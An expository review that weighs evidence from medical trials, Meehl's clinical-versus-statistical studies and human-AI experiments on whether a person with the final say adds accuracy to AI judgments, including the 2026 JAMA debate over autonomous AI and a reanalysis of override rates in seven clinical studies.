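# Do human-AI teams still judge better than AI alone? The evidence from medicine, chess and forecasting

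## What it means for a team to beat AI alone

Experts in many fields now see an AI system's answer when they make a judgment. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious area. A judge sees a computed risk score before setting bail. A doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a language model and reads its reply. Usually the software recommends and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, and the person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

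The accuracy argument for a final human judge, a person who sees the AI's output and then decides, is that this person will be right more often than the AI alone. Other arguments are that patients may not consent to diagnosis by machine, that somebody has to answer for a wrongful detention, and that citizens may not accept a ruling that no person made. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle these, and someone can consistently accept them while rejecting the accuracy argument.

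Testing the accuracy argument requires measuring how often the person is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the team is right. A team is any arrangement in which both shape the final answer. If the team is right more often than the person alone, that is augmentation. If it also beats the AI alone, that is complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

Augmentation is much the easier of the two to achieve. If the AI is far better than the person, someone who copies most of its answers and spoils a few will still do better than they would have alone, but worse than the AI alone. So augmentation is evidence that the AI helps the person, but not that the person improves the AI's answers. It is the right thing to measure where, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. On average, the teams in their collection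 did better than people working alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter standard as an inequality. Let $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{team}$ be the errors that the person, the AI and the team make on one set of cases. The team achieves complementarity when

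$$L_{team} < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

Strictly, the accuracy argument needs only $L_{team} < L_{AI}$. The two conditions are equivalent whenever the AI judges better than the person, which is the case in which anyone would consider removing the person.

Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality has limits. Nobody can check it until the true answers are known, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the screen today. It is also purely relative, so a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 42% of the time would achieve complementarity by reaching 45% together. And a gain of a tenth of a point satisfies it just as a gain of ten points does, no matter how many extra hours the team needs.

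### Two tasks from one experiment

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each 30 items to classify. Some participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them, some named the species of birds in photographs, and some labelled satellite images. The researchers scripted a mock AI to get 22 of the 30 items (73%) right in every task, but told participants that it was 90% accurate. It missed one of the 20 ordinary items and seven of the ten items from two difficult groups, such as very short reviews or woodpeckers that look alike. A third of the participants worked without the AI, a third saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus, on the difficult items, a note on how poorly it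 did with items of that kind.

On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, while the AI alone scored 73% and the team 69%. The team beat people alone by 14 points, which is augmentation, but scored four points lower than the AI alone. On birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. The team did better than either alone, which is complementarity.

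Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. That is plausible, but this experiment supports it only in part. The bird team did better than both people alone and the AI alone only when participants had the warning notes. On satellite images, people alone scored about 90%, far above the AI, but its help made no significant difference with or without the notes, so being better than the AI was not enough for people to benefit from its help. The groups were also small, about 25 people each, and the bird team's gain over unaided people only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

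Participants in the hotel study had enough information on the screen to beat the AI without reading a single review. Each review was either genuine or fake, so participants who were told that the AI was usually wrong about a certain kind of review could reverse its answer. Someone who did this on the flagged reviews and copied the AI on the ordinary ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. But Cabrera and colleagues found no significant improvement on the flagged reviews. The participants' gain came from copying the AI more often on the ordinary ones.

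### Scoring accuracy

Scoring was easy here because the researchers knew where each review came from. In medicine, researchers first have to choose a reference standard to stand in for the truth, such as a biopsy, a year of follow-up, or the majority opinion of a panel of specialists. The choice matters more as AI systems improve, because an AI scored against a panel's opinion is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with the panel.

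The percentage of correct answers also misleads when a disease is rare, so researchers report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, gives these figures for a Swedish trial called MASAI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard mammogram screening, with two readings of each image, or to screening with AI support.

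With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening round. Screening therefore caught 6.4 of 7.95 cancers, a sensitivity of 80.5%. With standard reading, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76, a sensitivity of about 74%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. A reader who called every mammogram normal would find no cancers but would still be right about 992 women in every 1,000, a higher percentage than either group in the trial achieved.

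Sensitivity and specificity have to be considered together, because anyone can raise sensitivity by sending more healthy women for further tests. If a team has the higher sensitivity and the AI alone has the higher specificity, which of them is more accurate depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. That problem does not arise in MASAI. It found that AI support beat standard reading, which is augmentation, but it had no group in which the AI read alone.

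For open-ended written cases, graders instead use a rubric that awards points for things such as naming plausible diagnoses, citing the findings for and against each, and proposing sensible next steps. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. These percentages are shares of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly.

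Much of the medical evidence comes from two kinds of experiment, and each leaves something out. One is the reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose true diagnoses the researchers already know. The set usually contains a far higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see, because a realistic sample of a few hundred mammograms would include only two or three cancers. The clinicians know this, and that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. They often also lack the earlier scans and the referring doctor's notes.

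A vignette is a written patient case. Whoever wrote it has already questioned and examined the patient and picked out what matters, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The doctor and the AI get the same text, so the doctor can't benefit from seeing how ill the patient looks. For these reasons, vignettes probably understate what a person adds. But they may also overstate it, because trial participants have time and know their work will be marked, while a tired doctor at the end of a long list of patients may accept whatever the AI suggests.

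### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong answer when one would have avoided the mistake without the machine. The idea is older than modern AI and grew out of research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues. They distinguish commission errors, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

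Sánchez describes a reader study in which inexperienced readers of mammograms were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. This alarming drop came from a simulated reading session, so it does not show how often such errors happen in a clinic, where the rate of wrong suggestions and the stakes are different. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also does not isolate the bias, since the AI may be wrong on images the readers would have misread anyway. Isolating it requires unaided readings of the same cases. The bird experiment had an equivalent, a group with no AI. On the woodpeckers, where the mock AI was wrong four times out of five, people who saw only its answers did significantly worse than that group.

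Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than their own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and looked for a cause in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business-school students had done. Most began with a practice round of 15 students, in which they saw the results of their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

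The model forecast much better than people did in this task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, against 0.16 for people's. Yet participants who had watched the model forecast chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had just seen it beat them. Seeing the model err lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did little to their confidence in themselves. These results may not fully carry over to a clinic or a court, because participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues thus explain why people refuse a good model altogether, which is a slightly different question from how often a person with the final say will override a single answer.

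A person who accepts everything the AI proposes gets exactly the same results as the AI alone. Automation bias can therefore wipe out the benefit of having a person there, but it cannot by itself make the team worse than the AI. The team can do worse only if the person overrides the AI by rejecting its answer.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this long before there was much AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each man he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, favoured success on parole. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this tally at predicting success and much worse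 at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighed the facts in their head; in statistical prediction, a formula combined them. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, the total depending on how strictly one chose them. Some of the formulas were very crude. In one study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, questionnaires and a personal interview. An equation using only school rank and an aptitude score predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

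By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared clinicians with formulas. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and eight favoured the clinician. The eight had no field or profession in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the studies statistically in 2000 and put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. Because so many studies were ties, the evidence that experts very seldom beat formulas is stronger than the evidence that formulas beat experts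 by a wide margin.

Most of this work compared the person with the formula and never measured a team. Clinicians objected that the comparison was false because they used both methods. Grove and Meehl replied that researchers may well learn from both, but someone with a file of facts about one parolee still needs some way to combine those facts into one prediction.

Meehl himself saw a case for overriding the formula. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will very likely go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it. A broken-leg case is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the formula or model omits. But few facts are as decisive as a broken leg, and an expert who mistakes weaker facts for decisive ones will throw away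 good predictions.

One of the studies in Meehl's book came close to testing this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes to an hour, which gave them a fair chance to notice unusual facts that the formula left out. According to an excerpt quoted by Rufus Pollock, the weaker counsellors caught up with the better ones when allowed to use the formula's table. But counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

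## Three views on whether a human still adds accuracy

In August 2026 four writers argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone is likely to do the cognitive work of medicine better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Their opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, put doctors who use AI in much the same position as Meehl's counsellors. The writers were Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, his research assistant; Neal Khosla, who runs an AI clinic company; and Neal's father Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist.

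Medical associations hold the opposite view, that the best care comes from a doctor who uses AI. A smaller group, concerned mainly with radiology, thinks the problem is having a doctor and an AI judge the same case, and would give them separate work.

### The case for AI alone

Emanuel and his co-authors argue roughly as follows:

1. Large language models already match or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing the relevant information out of a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease.
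2. The gap will widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So a doctor who checks the AI's work on these tasks will probably make care worse.

To show that models have caught up, the four cite comparisons published since January 2024. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists on a subset of those cases. The claim about chronic disease covers only diabetes, high cholesterol, osteoarthritis and breast cancer.

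But someone who believes in teams could accept all of this, because AI beating doctors is only a reason to replace a doctor who works alone. The essay's conclusion also requires that an AI good enough to beat the doctor beats the doctor and AI working together. For this, the essay cites the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people on average made the answers worse when the AI was better than they were, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. It also cites chess, where, by its account, programs had overtaken human-computer teams by 2017.

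The clinical review is weaker evidence than the pooled experiments that adding a human lowers accuracy. Medical Economics quotes it as finding that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which could mean that the two tied. In that case, involving the doctor would take extra time without making the judgments any more or less accurate.

The word "consistently" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI is better on every kind of case, which would give a doctor very little basis for deciding when to overrule it. But if the AI is only better on average, a doctor could still help where it is weak. In Cabrera and colleagues' hotel-review task, people could have beaten the AI by reversing its answers on the flagged reviews, but they didn't. Emanuel and his co-authors think doctors are in roughly the same position.

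Their main explanation is algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel adds that the better the AI is, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a superb doctor corrects all 100 errors but wrongly overrules two correct answers. The team gets 998 right, 98 more than the AI alone. If the AI is right about 999 patients, and the same doctor corrects its one error but again overrules two correct answers, the team still gets 998 right, which is one fewer than the AI alone.

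So the argument can hold even if doctors are good at checking the AI, but it assumes that they keep overruling it at about the same rate even as it improves. Doctors who repeatedly saw it proved right might overrule it less often, which would reduce the harm.

The four predict that AI able to outperform doctors on its own will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026) restated the claim in September 2026, with a title that limits it to "some medical tasks". The essay excludes surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy because they require manual work. It also excludes radiology, according to the summary in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there and the two still work best together. This exception is consistent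 with the argument, which applies only where AI outperforms doctors. The four also concede that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, and that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

Their choice of studies is more contentious. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet some of their own evidence comes from GPT-4, which is also out of date. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because if models only get better, an old model's win over doctors is still evidence for newer models, whereas a draw is little guide to how newer models would do. But that reasoning applies only to contests between AI and doctors. Doctors could get better or worse at using models as the models improve, so old studies of teams are less reliable for predicting how future teams will perform.

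Financial interests are also at issue. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and criticizes JAMA's press release for calling an opinion column a peer-reviewed study. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, was less bothered. He replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would happily see every one answered by someone with no such stake. The doctors who objected also have a stake, since the essay proposes to automate their work. These interests can't show whether the argument is right, but they are a good reason to look closely at which studies the four left out.

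### The case for a doctor using AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists. In June 2026 its House of Delegates resolved to lobby for rules under which AI tools work at the direction of the treating physician, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). The American College of Physicians took the same position in *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024). Ordinary doctors seem to agree. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight.

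Little of this is about accuracy. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. On LinkedIn, as The Medical Republic reports, he allowed that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but said that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Both points may be true, but neither shows that a doctor's review makes a diagnosis more likely to be right. In the LinkedIn remark, Whyte comes close to conceding the accuracy argument for the tasks the essay names.

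Whyte disputed the evidence when he spoke to Wired. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wired article, he objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, which medicine regards as its gold standard, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions.

Radiologists have offered a better reason to expect the team to help: people and AI make different mistakes. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, one of two radiologists interviewed for *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), said that her practice had tried several AI models on thousands of scans. She said the models found disease that doctors had missed, and doctors who understood the technology found disease that the models had missed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, offers an explanation. Human readers often go wrong because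 they are tired, distracted or fail to notice something, while AI tends to go wrong on unfamiliar kinds of case or when it lacks context. The team can benefit from these differences only if somebody can tell, on a given scan, whether the human or the AI is mistaken.

Doctors may also know things that the model does not. According to Medical Economics, the American College of Physicians warns that flawed inputs produce flawed outputs, and somebody has to notice the flaws. Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has made the fullest version of this argument. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he puts AI-aided doctors in the top tier of care and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". The JAMA essay names him as an opponent.

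Wachter answered the essay online, then published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). In his answer, he accepted their main premise for cases in which the AI receives a "curated set of facts", and agreed that doctors who intervene in such cases may get in the way. But he argued that patients usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so a doctor has to ask. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less well when laypeople described them than when it received written vignettes.

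A reader who commented on Prasad's post went further, arguing that doctors add nothing to a written case because an expert has already made sure it is complete and true, leaving them nothing to correct. A real medical record may repeat a ten-year-old misdiagnosis in every note, and the doctor may be the only one trying to find out whether the diagnosis is right. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the doctor has a fact that the model lacks, in this case that the file is wrong. This would explain why doctors add so little to AI's accuracy in trials with written cases. But the reader cited no comparison of doctors using AI with AI alone on real records.

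Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms. Where the case described the worst headache of the patient's life, the participant typed that it was a bad headache, a mistake the actual patient would not make. That is a fair criticism, but part of their own counter-evidence has a similar weakness, because the patients were actors in the study where Google's experimental system AMIE drew out complaints better than doctors did.

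They have better evidence in a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended better treatments than the doctors did, although the doctors had access to its recommendations. The doctors may not have read them, so the study is clearer evidence that the AI beat the doctors than that it beat doctors working with AI.

Wachter, the opponent whom the essay singles out, conceded more when he introduced Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply. He agrees with them that AI will eventually be able to build an accurate picture of a messy real case. He still disagrees about how much of medicine consists of other things that doctors bring to a patient, and about how long patients will value them. His long-run case therefore does not rest on accuracy. He compares doctors to a doorman, whose employer may discover what else he did only after installing an automatic door. Emanuel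 and Baker-Butler answered that nobody dies because a building keeps its doorman, while doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, base little of their case for keeping doctors involved on accuracy. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records, but argue that a doctor's lasting role is to answer for the decision that follows. Choosing which risks a particular patient should run has no correct answer, so it can't be scored in an experiment on accuracy. They also argue, without presenting it as a finding, that a doctor who will answer for the result weighs the options differently. That could be tested, at least on decisions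 that do have a right answer.

The remaining defence of the team is that the disappointing results so far come from doctors using AI badly. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist whom Orenstein also interviewed, believes that AI and people together are better than either alone, and takes the recent studies to the contrary as a sign that clinicians need training. He may be right, but anyone could explain any bad result this way, so the claim needs evidence that a trained group beats AI alone. Training also may not fix the problem that everyday experience with a good AI teaches people to stop checking it. In an interview with Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter himself recalled a legal scholar's worry about the doctor who has learned to trust an AI after watching it be right the last 20 times.

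### The case for separate roles

Radiology is the one field that Emanuel and his co-authors leave to doctors and AI working together. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, have studied that partnership and think it is going badly. In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they argued that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same job side by side. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. They sometimes defer to it too much, which is automation bias, and sometimes discount its correct findings, which he calls automation neglect.

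Rajpurkar and Topol propose three arrangements. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that they favour one they call case allocation, in which some scans go to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both, depending on how complex or clear-cut they are. This is a form of routing, which means sending each case to the person or the AI by a rule. The other two arrangements divide the work on a single scan. In one, the AI gathers the patient's history from the records before a radiologist reads the scan, and in the other, the radiologist reads the scan first and the AI drafts the report. Only the radiologist makes a diagnosis in these two arrangements, so there is no AI diagnosis to override.

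Advocates of separate roles give the example of an AI that clears normal screening scans and passes the abnormal ones to a radiologist. If ten of 1,000 scans show disease, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags nine of those ten but also 99 healthy ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. Of the 892 scans it clears, 891 are healthy. Kottler likewise says that where disease is rare, doctors need to check an AI's alarms but can rely on it more to rule disease out. Langlotz, who believes in teams, also thinks AI may do best with no human oversight on screening scans that are almost certainly normal.

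However, the figure of 891 out of 892 makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because disease is so rare here that even a coin toss would be right about 99% of the scans it cleared. A hospital needs to know whether radiologists reading the same scans would have caught the one the AI missed, and how many false alarms they would have raised.

Separate roles also leave somebody with a hard decision. Radiologists usually decide scan by scan whether to believe the AI, but with case allocation, whoever writes the rule decides in advance which kinds of scan the AI handles better. That ought to be easier, because they can check the rule against thousands of past results and aren't tired from a night shift. But the rule will fail if the AI makes its worst mistakes on scans that look simple.

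Rajpurkar and Topol write that neither full integration nor complete automation looks best on current evidence, and they want pilot programmes in real clinics before anyone relies on their scheme. Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that makes radiology AI, also told Orenstein that the evidence of bias comes from fairly narrow tools. He thinks systems that look for many conditions at once might make real synergy possible.

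### Where the views part

Whether people and AI are wrong on the same cases matters to all three views, but in different ways. If their errors overlapped completely, a doctor could never correct the AI's mistakes, and AI alone would be the better choice wherever it was more accurate. Partial overlap leaves room for improvement but doesn't show who should make it. A routing rule can use only differences that follow a pattern, such as the AI doing badly on one kind of scan. If the differences are scattered, only someone looking at the individual case has a chance of spotting them, which favours a final human judge.

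That judge also has to know when to override the AI. Emanuel and his co-authors agree with Rajpurkar and Topol that doctors mostly don't, while Langlotz thinks they could learn. The most direct evidence would be a count of how many overrides fixed an error and how many introduced one, which a trial that reports only final scores doesn't provide.

Results from test cases may not hold in a clinic. Southwick reports Topol's comment that the JAMA essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, is also cautious about comparisons between doctors and AI, most of which use simulated vignettes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, adds that doing better on a measurable task need not make patients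 healthier. The lack of evidence from real clinics also weakens the case for teams, since showing that a doctor improves on an AI there requires a group in which the AI works alone. Emanuel says such studies are scarce partly because nobody has settled who would be liable for the AI's mistakes or how to pay for its work.

The last disagreement is about whether any human advantage will survive better models. Emanuel responded to objections by saying that he and his co-authors were forecasting four years ahead, and asked whether anyone doubted that AI would be far ahead of doctors by then, according to IT之家. Prasad thought it entirely possible that AI would outdo doctors and that doctors would make its answers worse, but saw little point in arguing about the future. Waiting for evidence is a problem because the evidence quickly goes out of date. By the time the essay appeared, newer models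 had superseded GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, which produced some of its main results, as epocrates points out.

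## When a combination can beat its better member

A human who makes the final judgment can change the AI's score only by correcting an answer that the AI got wrong or spoiling one that it got right. So the team beats the AI alone exactly when the human corrects more answers than they spoil. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a test that works on any experiment with a record of every answer.

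They describe each judgment with three digits, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The digits stand for the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, in that order. So 101 is a judgment on which the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept to the right answer. The AI's accuracy is the share of judgments with a 1 in the middle, and the team's accuracy is the share with a 1 at the end. The patterns 011 and 111 count towards both, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

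$$P(\text{team right}) - P(\text{AI right}) = \underbrace{[P(101)+P(001)]}_{\text{AI errors repaired}} - \underbrace{[P(010)+P(110)]}_{\text{correct AI answers spoiled}}$$

The patterns 001 and 110 can occur, though they look odd, because people sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agreed. Complementarity requires both this difference and the matching difference between the team and the person to be positive. None of this depends on any assumption about how people weigh advice.

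It helps to restate the condition with rates. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $r$ the share of its errors that the team repairs, and $w$ the share of its correct answers that the team spoils. The team gains $e\,r$ and loses $(1-e)\,w$, so it beats the AI if

$$e\,r > (1-e)\,w, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad e > \frac{w}{r+w}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even error rate. Suppose a doctor repairs half of the AI's errors and spoils only 5% of its correct answers. The break-even rate is then 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the AI is wrong about 200 of 1,000 patients, the doctor repairs 100 answers and spoils 40. If it is wrong about 50, the same doctor repairs 25 and spoils about 47. This generalizes Emanuel's point about improving AI, and it likewise assumes that $r$ and $w$ stay fixed.

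### Knee scans and colonoscopies

In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyse, 12 radiologists classified lesions on 120 knee MRI scans. Each gave an answer alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, then gave a final answer. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) first reported the study. The published counts add up to 1,548 judgments, 108 more than the 1,440 that 12 radiologists reading 120 scans each would produce.

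| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI both right | 947 | 11 |
| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 202 | 21 |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 46 | 238 |
| Radiologist and AI both wrong | 1 | 82 |

The AI alone was right on 1,242 judgments (80.2%), the radiologists alone on 1,181 (76.3%) and the team on 1,196 (77.3%). The team showed augmentation, since it beat the radiologists by one percentage point, but it did about three points worse than the AI.

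The AI made 306 errors, so $e$ was 19.8%. The team corrected 203 of them, which makes $r$ 66%, and turned 249 of the AI's 1,242 correct answers into errors, which makes $w$ 20%. The break-even error rate was therefore 0.20/(0.66 + 0.20), or about 23%. Because the AI's error rate was lower than that, the team made 249 − 203 = 46 more errors than the AI alone. With the same $r$ and $w$, these radiologists would have improved on an AI that was right 75% of the time.

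The radiologists did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted it too little. They overrode it 452 times and were right to do so 203 times, or 45%. On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve on the AI only if more than half of them are right. Most of the 249 wrong overrides came from the 284 judgments on which the radiologist's own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, because the radiologist switched to the AI's answer only 46 times. On 223 of the AI's errors, the radiologist's own answer was right, and the radiologist kept it 202 times. Keeping it all 223 times would have raised the number of correct overrides to 224, still fewer than the 249 wrong ones.

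A perfect arbiter, who always picked the right answer when either the radiologist or the AI had it, would have failed only on the 83 judgments where both were wrong, and so been 94.6% correct, 14 percentage points better than the AI. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggests that teams should have to beat this arbiter, and proves that nobody can do so just by choosing between the two answers. That seems too strict a test for deciding whether to keep the person, since a team could be far more accurate than the AI and still fail it. But comparing a team with the arbiter is a good way to measure how often the team went wrong when one member was right.

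Doctors did much better in a colonoscopy study by Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 short videos of lesions and judged whether each was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later they watched the same videos with a real AI system's diagnosis on the screen. The true answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue. According to Campagner and colleagues' counts, the endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 80%.

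The endoscopists corrected 1,199 of the AI's 2,865 errors (42%), a smaller share than the radiologists did. But they changed only 424 of its 7,715 correct answers to wrong ones (5.5%). At those rates, the break-even point was an AI error rate of about 12%, far below the actual rate of 27%.

The endoscopists managed this by being selective about the AI's advice. When the AI was right, its advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice divided those odds by only 1.85. Reverberi and colleagues also asked the endoscopists how sure they were about each lesion and how sure the AI seemed, and found that the endoscopists gave more weight to whichever judgment seemed more reliable. The AI's diagnosis could change from frame to frame of the video, which may have helped them tell when it was unsure.

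The 73% figure probably understates the AI's accuracy. The endoscopists saw no clear verdict from the AI on some lesions, and Reverberi and colleagues scored its accuracy both excluding those lesions and counting them as errors. The counts cover 10,580 of the 10,584 possible judgments, so they almost certainly include the unclear lesions as errors. If so, some of the 1,199 repairs are cases in which a doctor supplied a missing answer, which is easier than catching a wrong one.

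### Seven studies

Campagner and colleagues give the same counts for five other sets of clinical judgments. The rates below follow from those counts.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | AI error rate $e$ | Errors repaired $r$ | Correct answers spoiled $w$ | Break-even $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23.2% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 37.8% |
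| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 25.2% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 20.1% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 14.2% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.5% |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 11.6% |

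The team achieved complementarity only in the last three, where the people were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the people, and the team did worse than the AI. So in none of these studies did people improve the results of an AI that was more accurate than they were, which is the case that matters for the accuracy argument. Some of the four failures were less clear than others; on inflammation, the team fell short of the AI by only 21 of 4,480 judgments.

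Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't much support that explanation. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the doctors in two of the three successful studies did, but they overrode it too often. Simple arithmetic explains more of the pattern. On a yes-or-no question, if the AI is more accurate than the person, it must be right in most of their disagreements. A person who sticks to their own view and can't tell when the AI is wrong will therefore introduce more errors than they correct.

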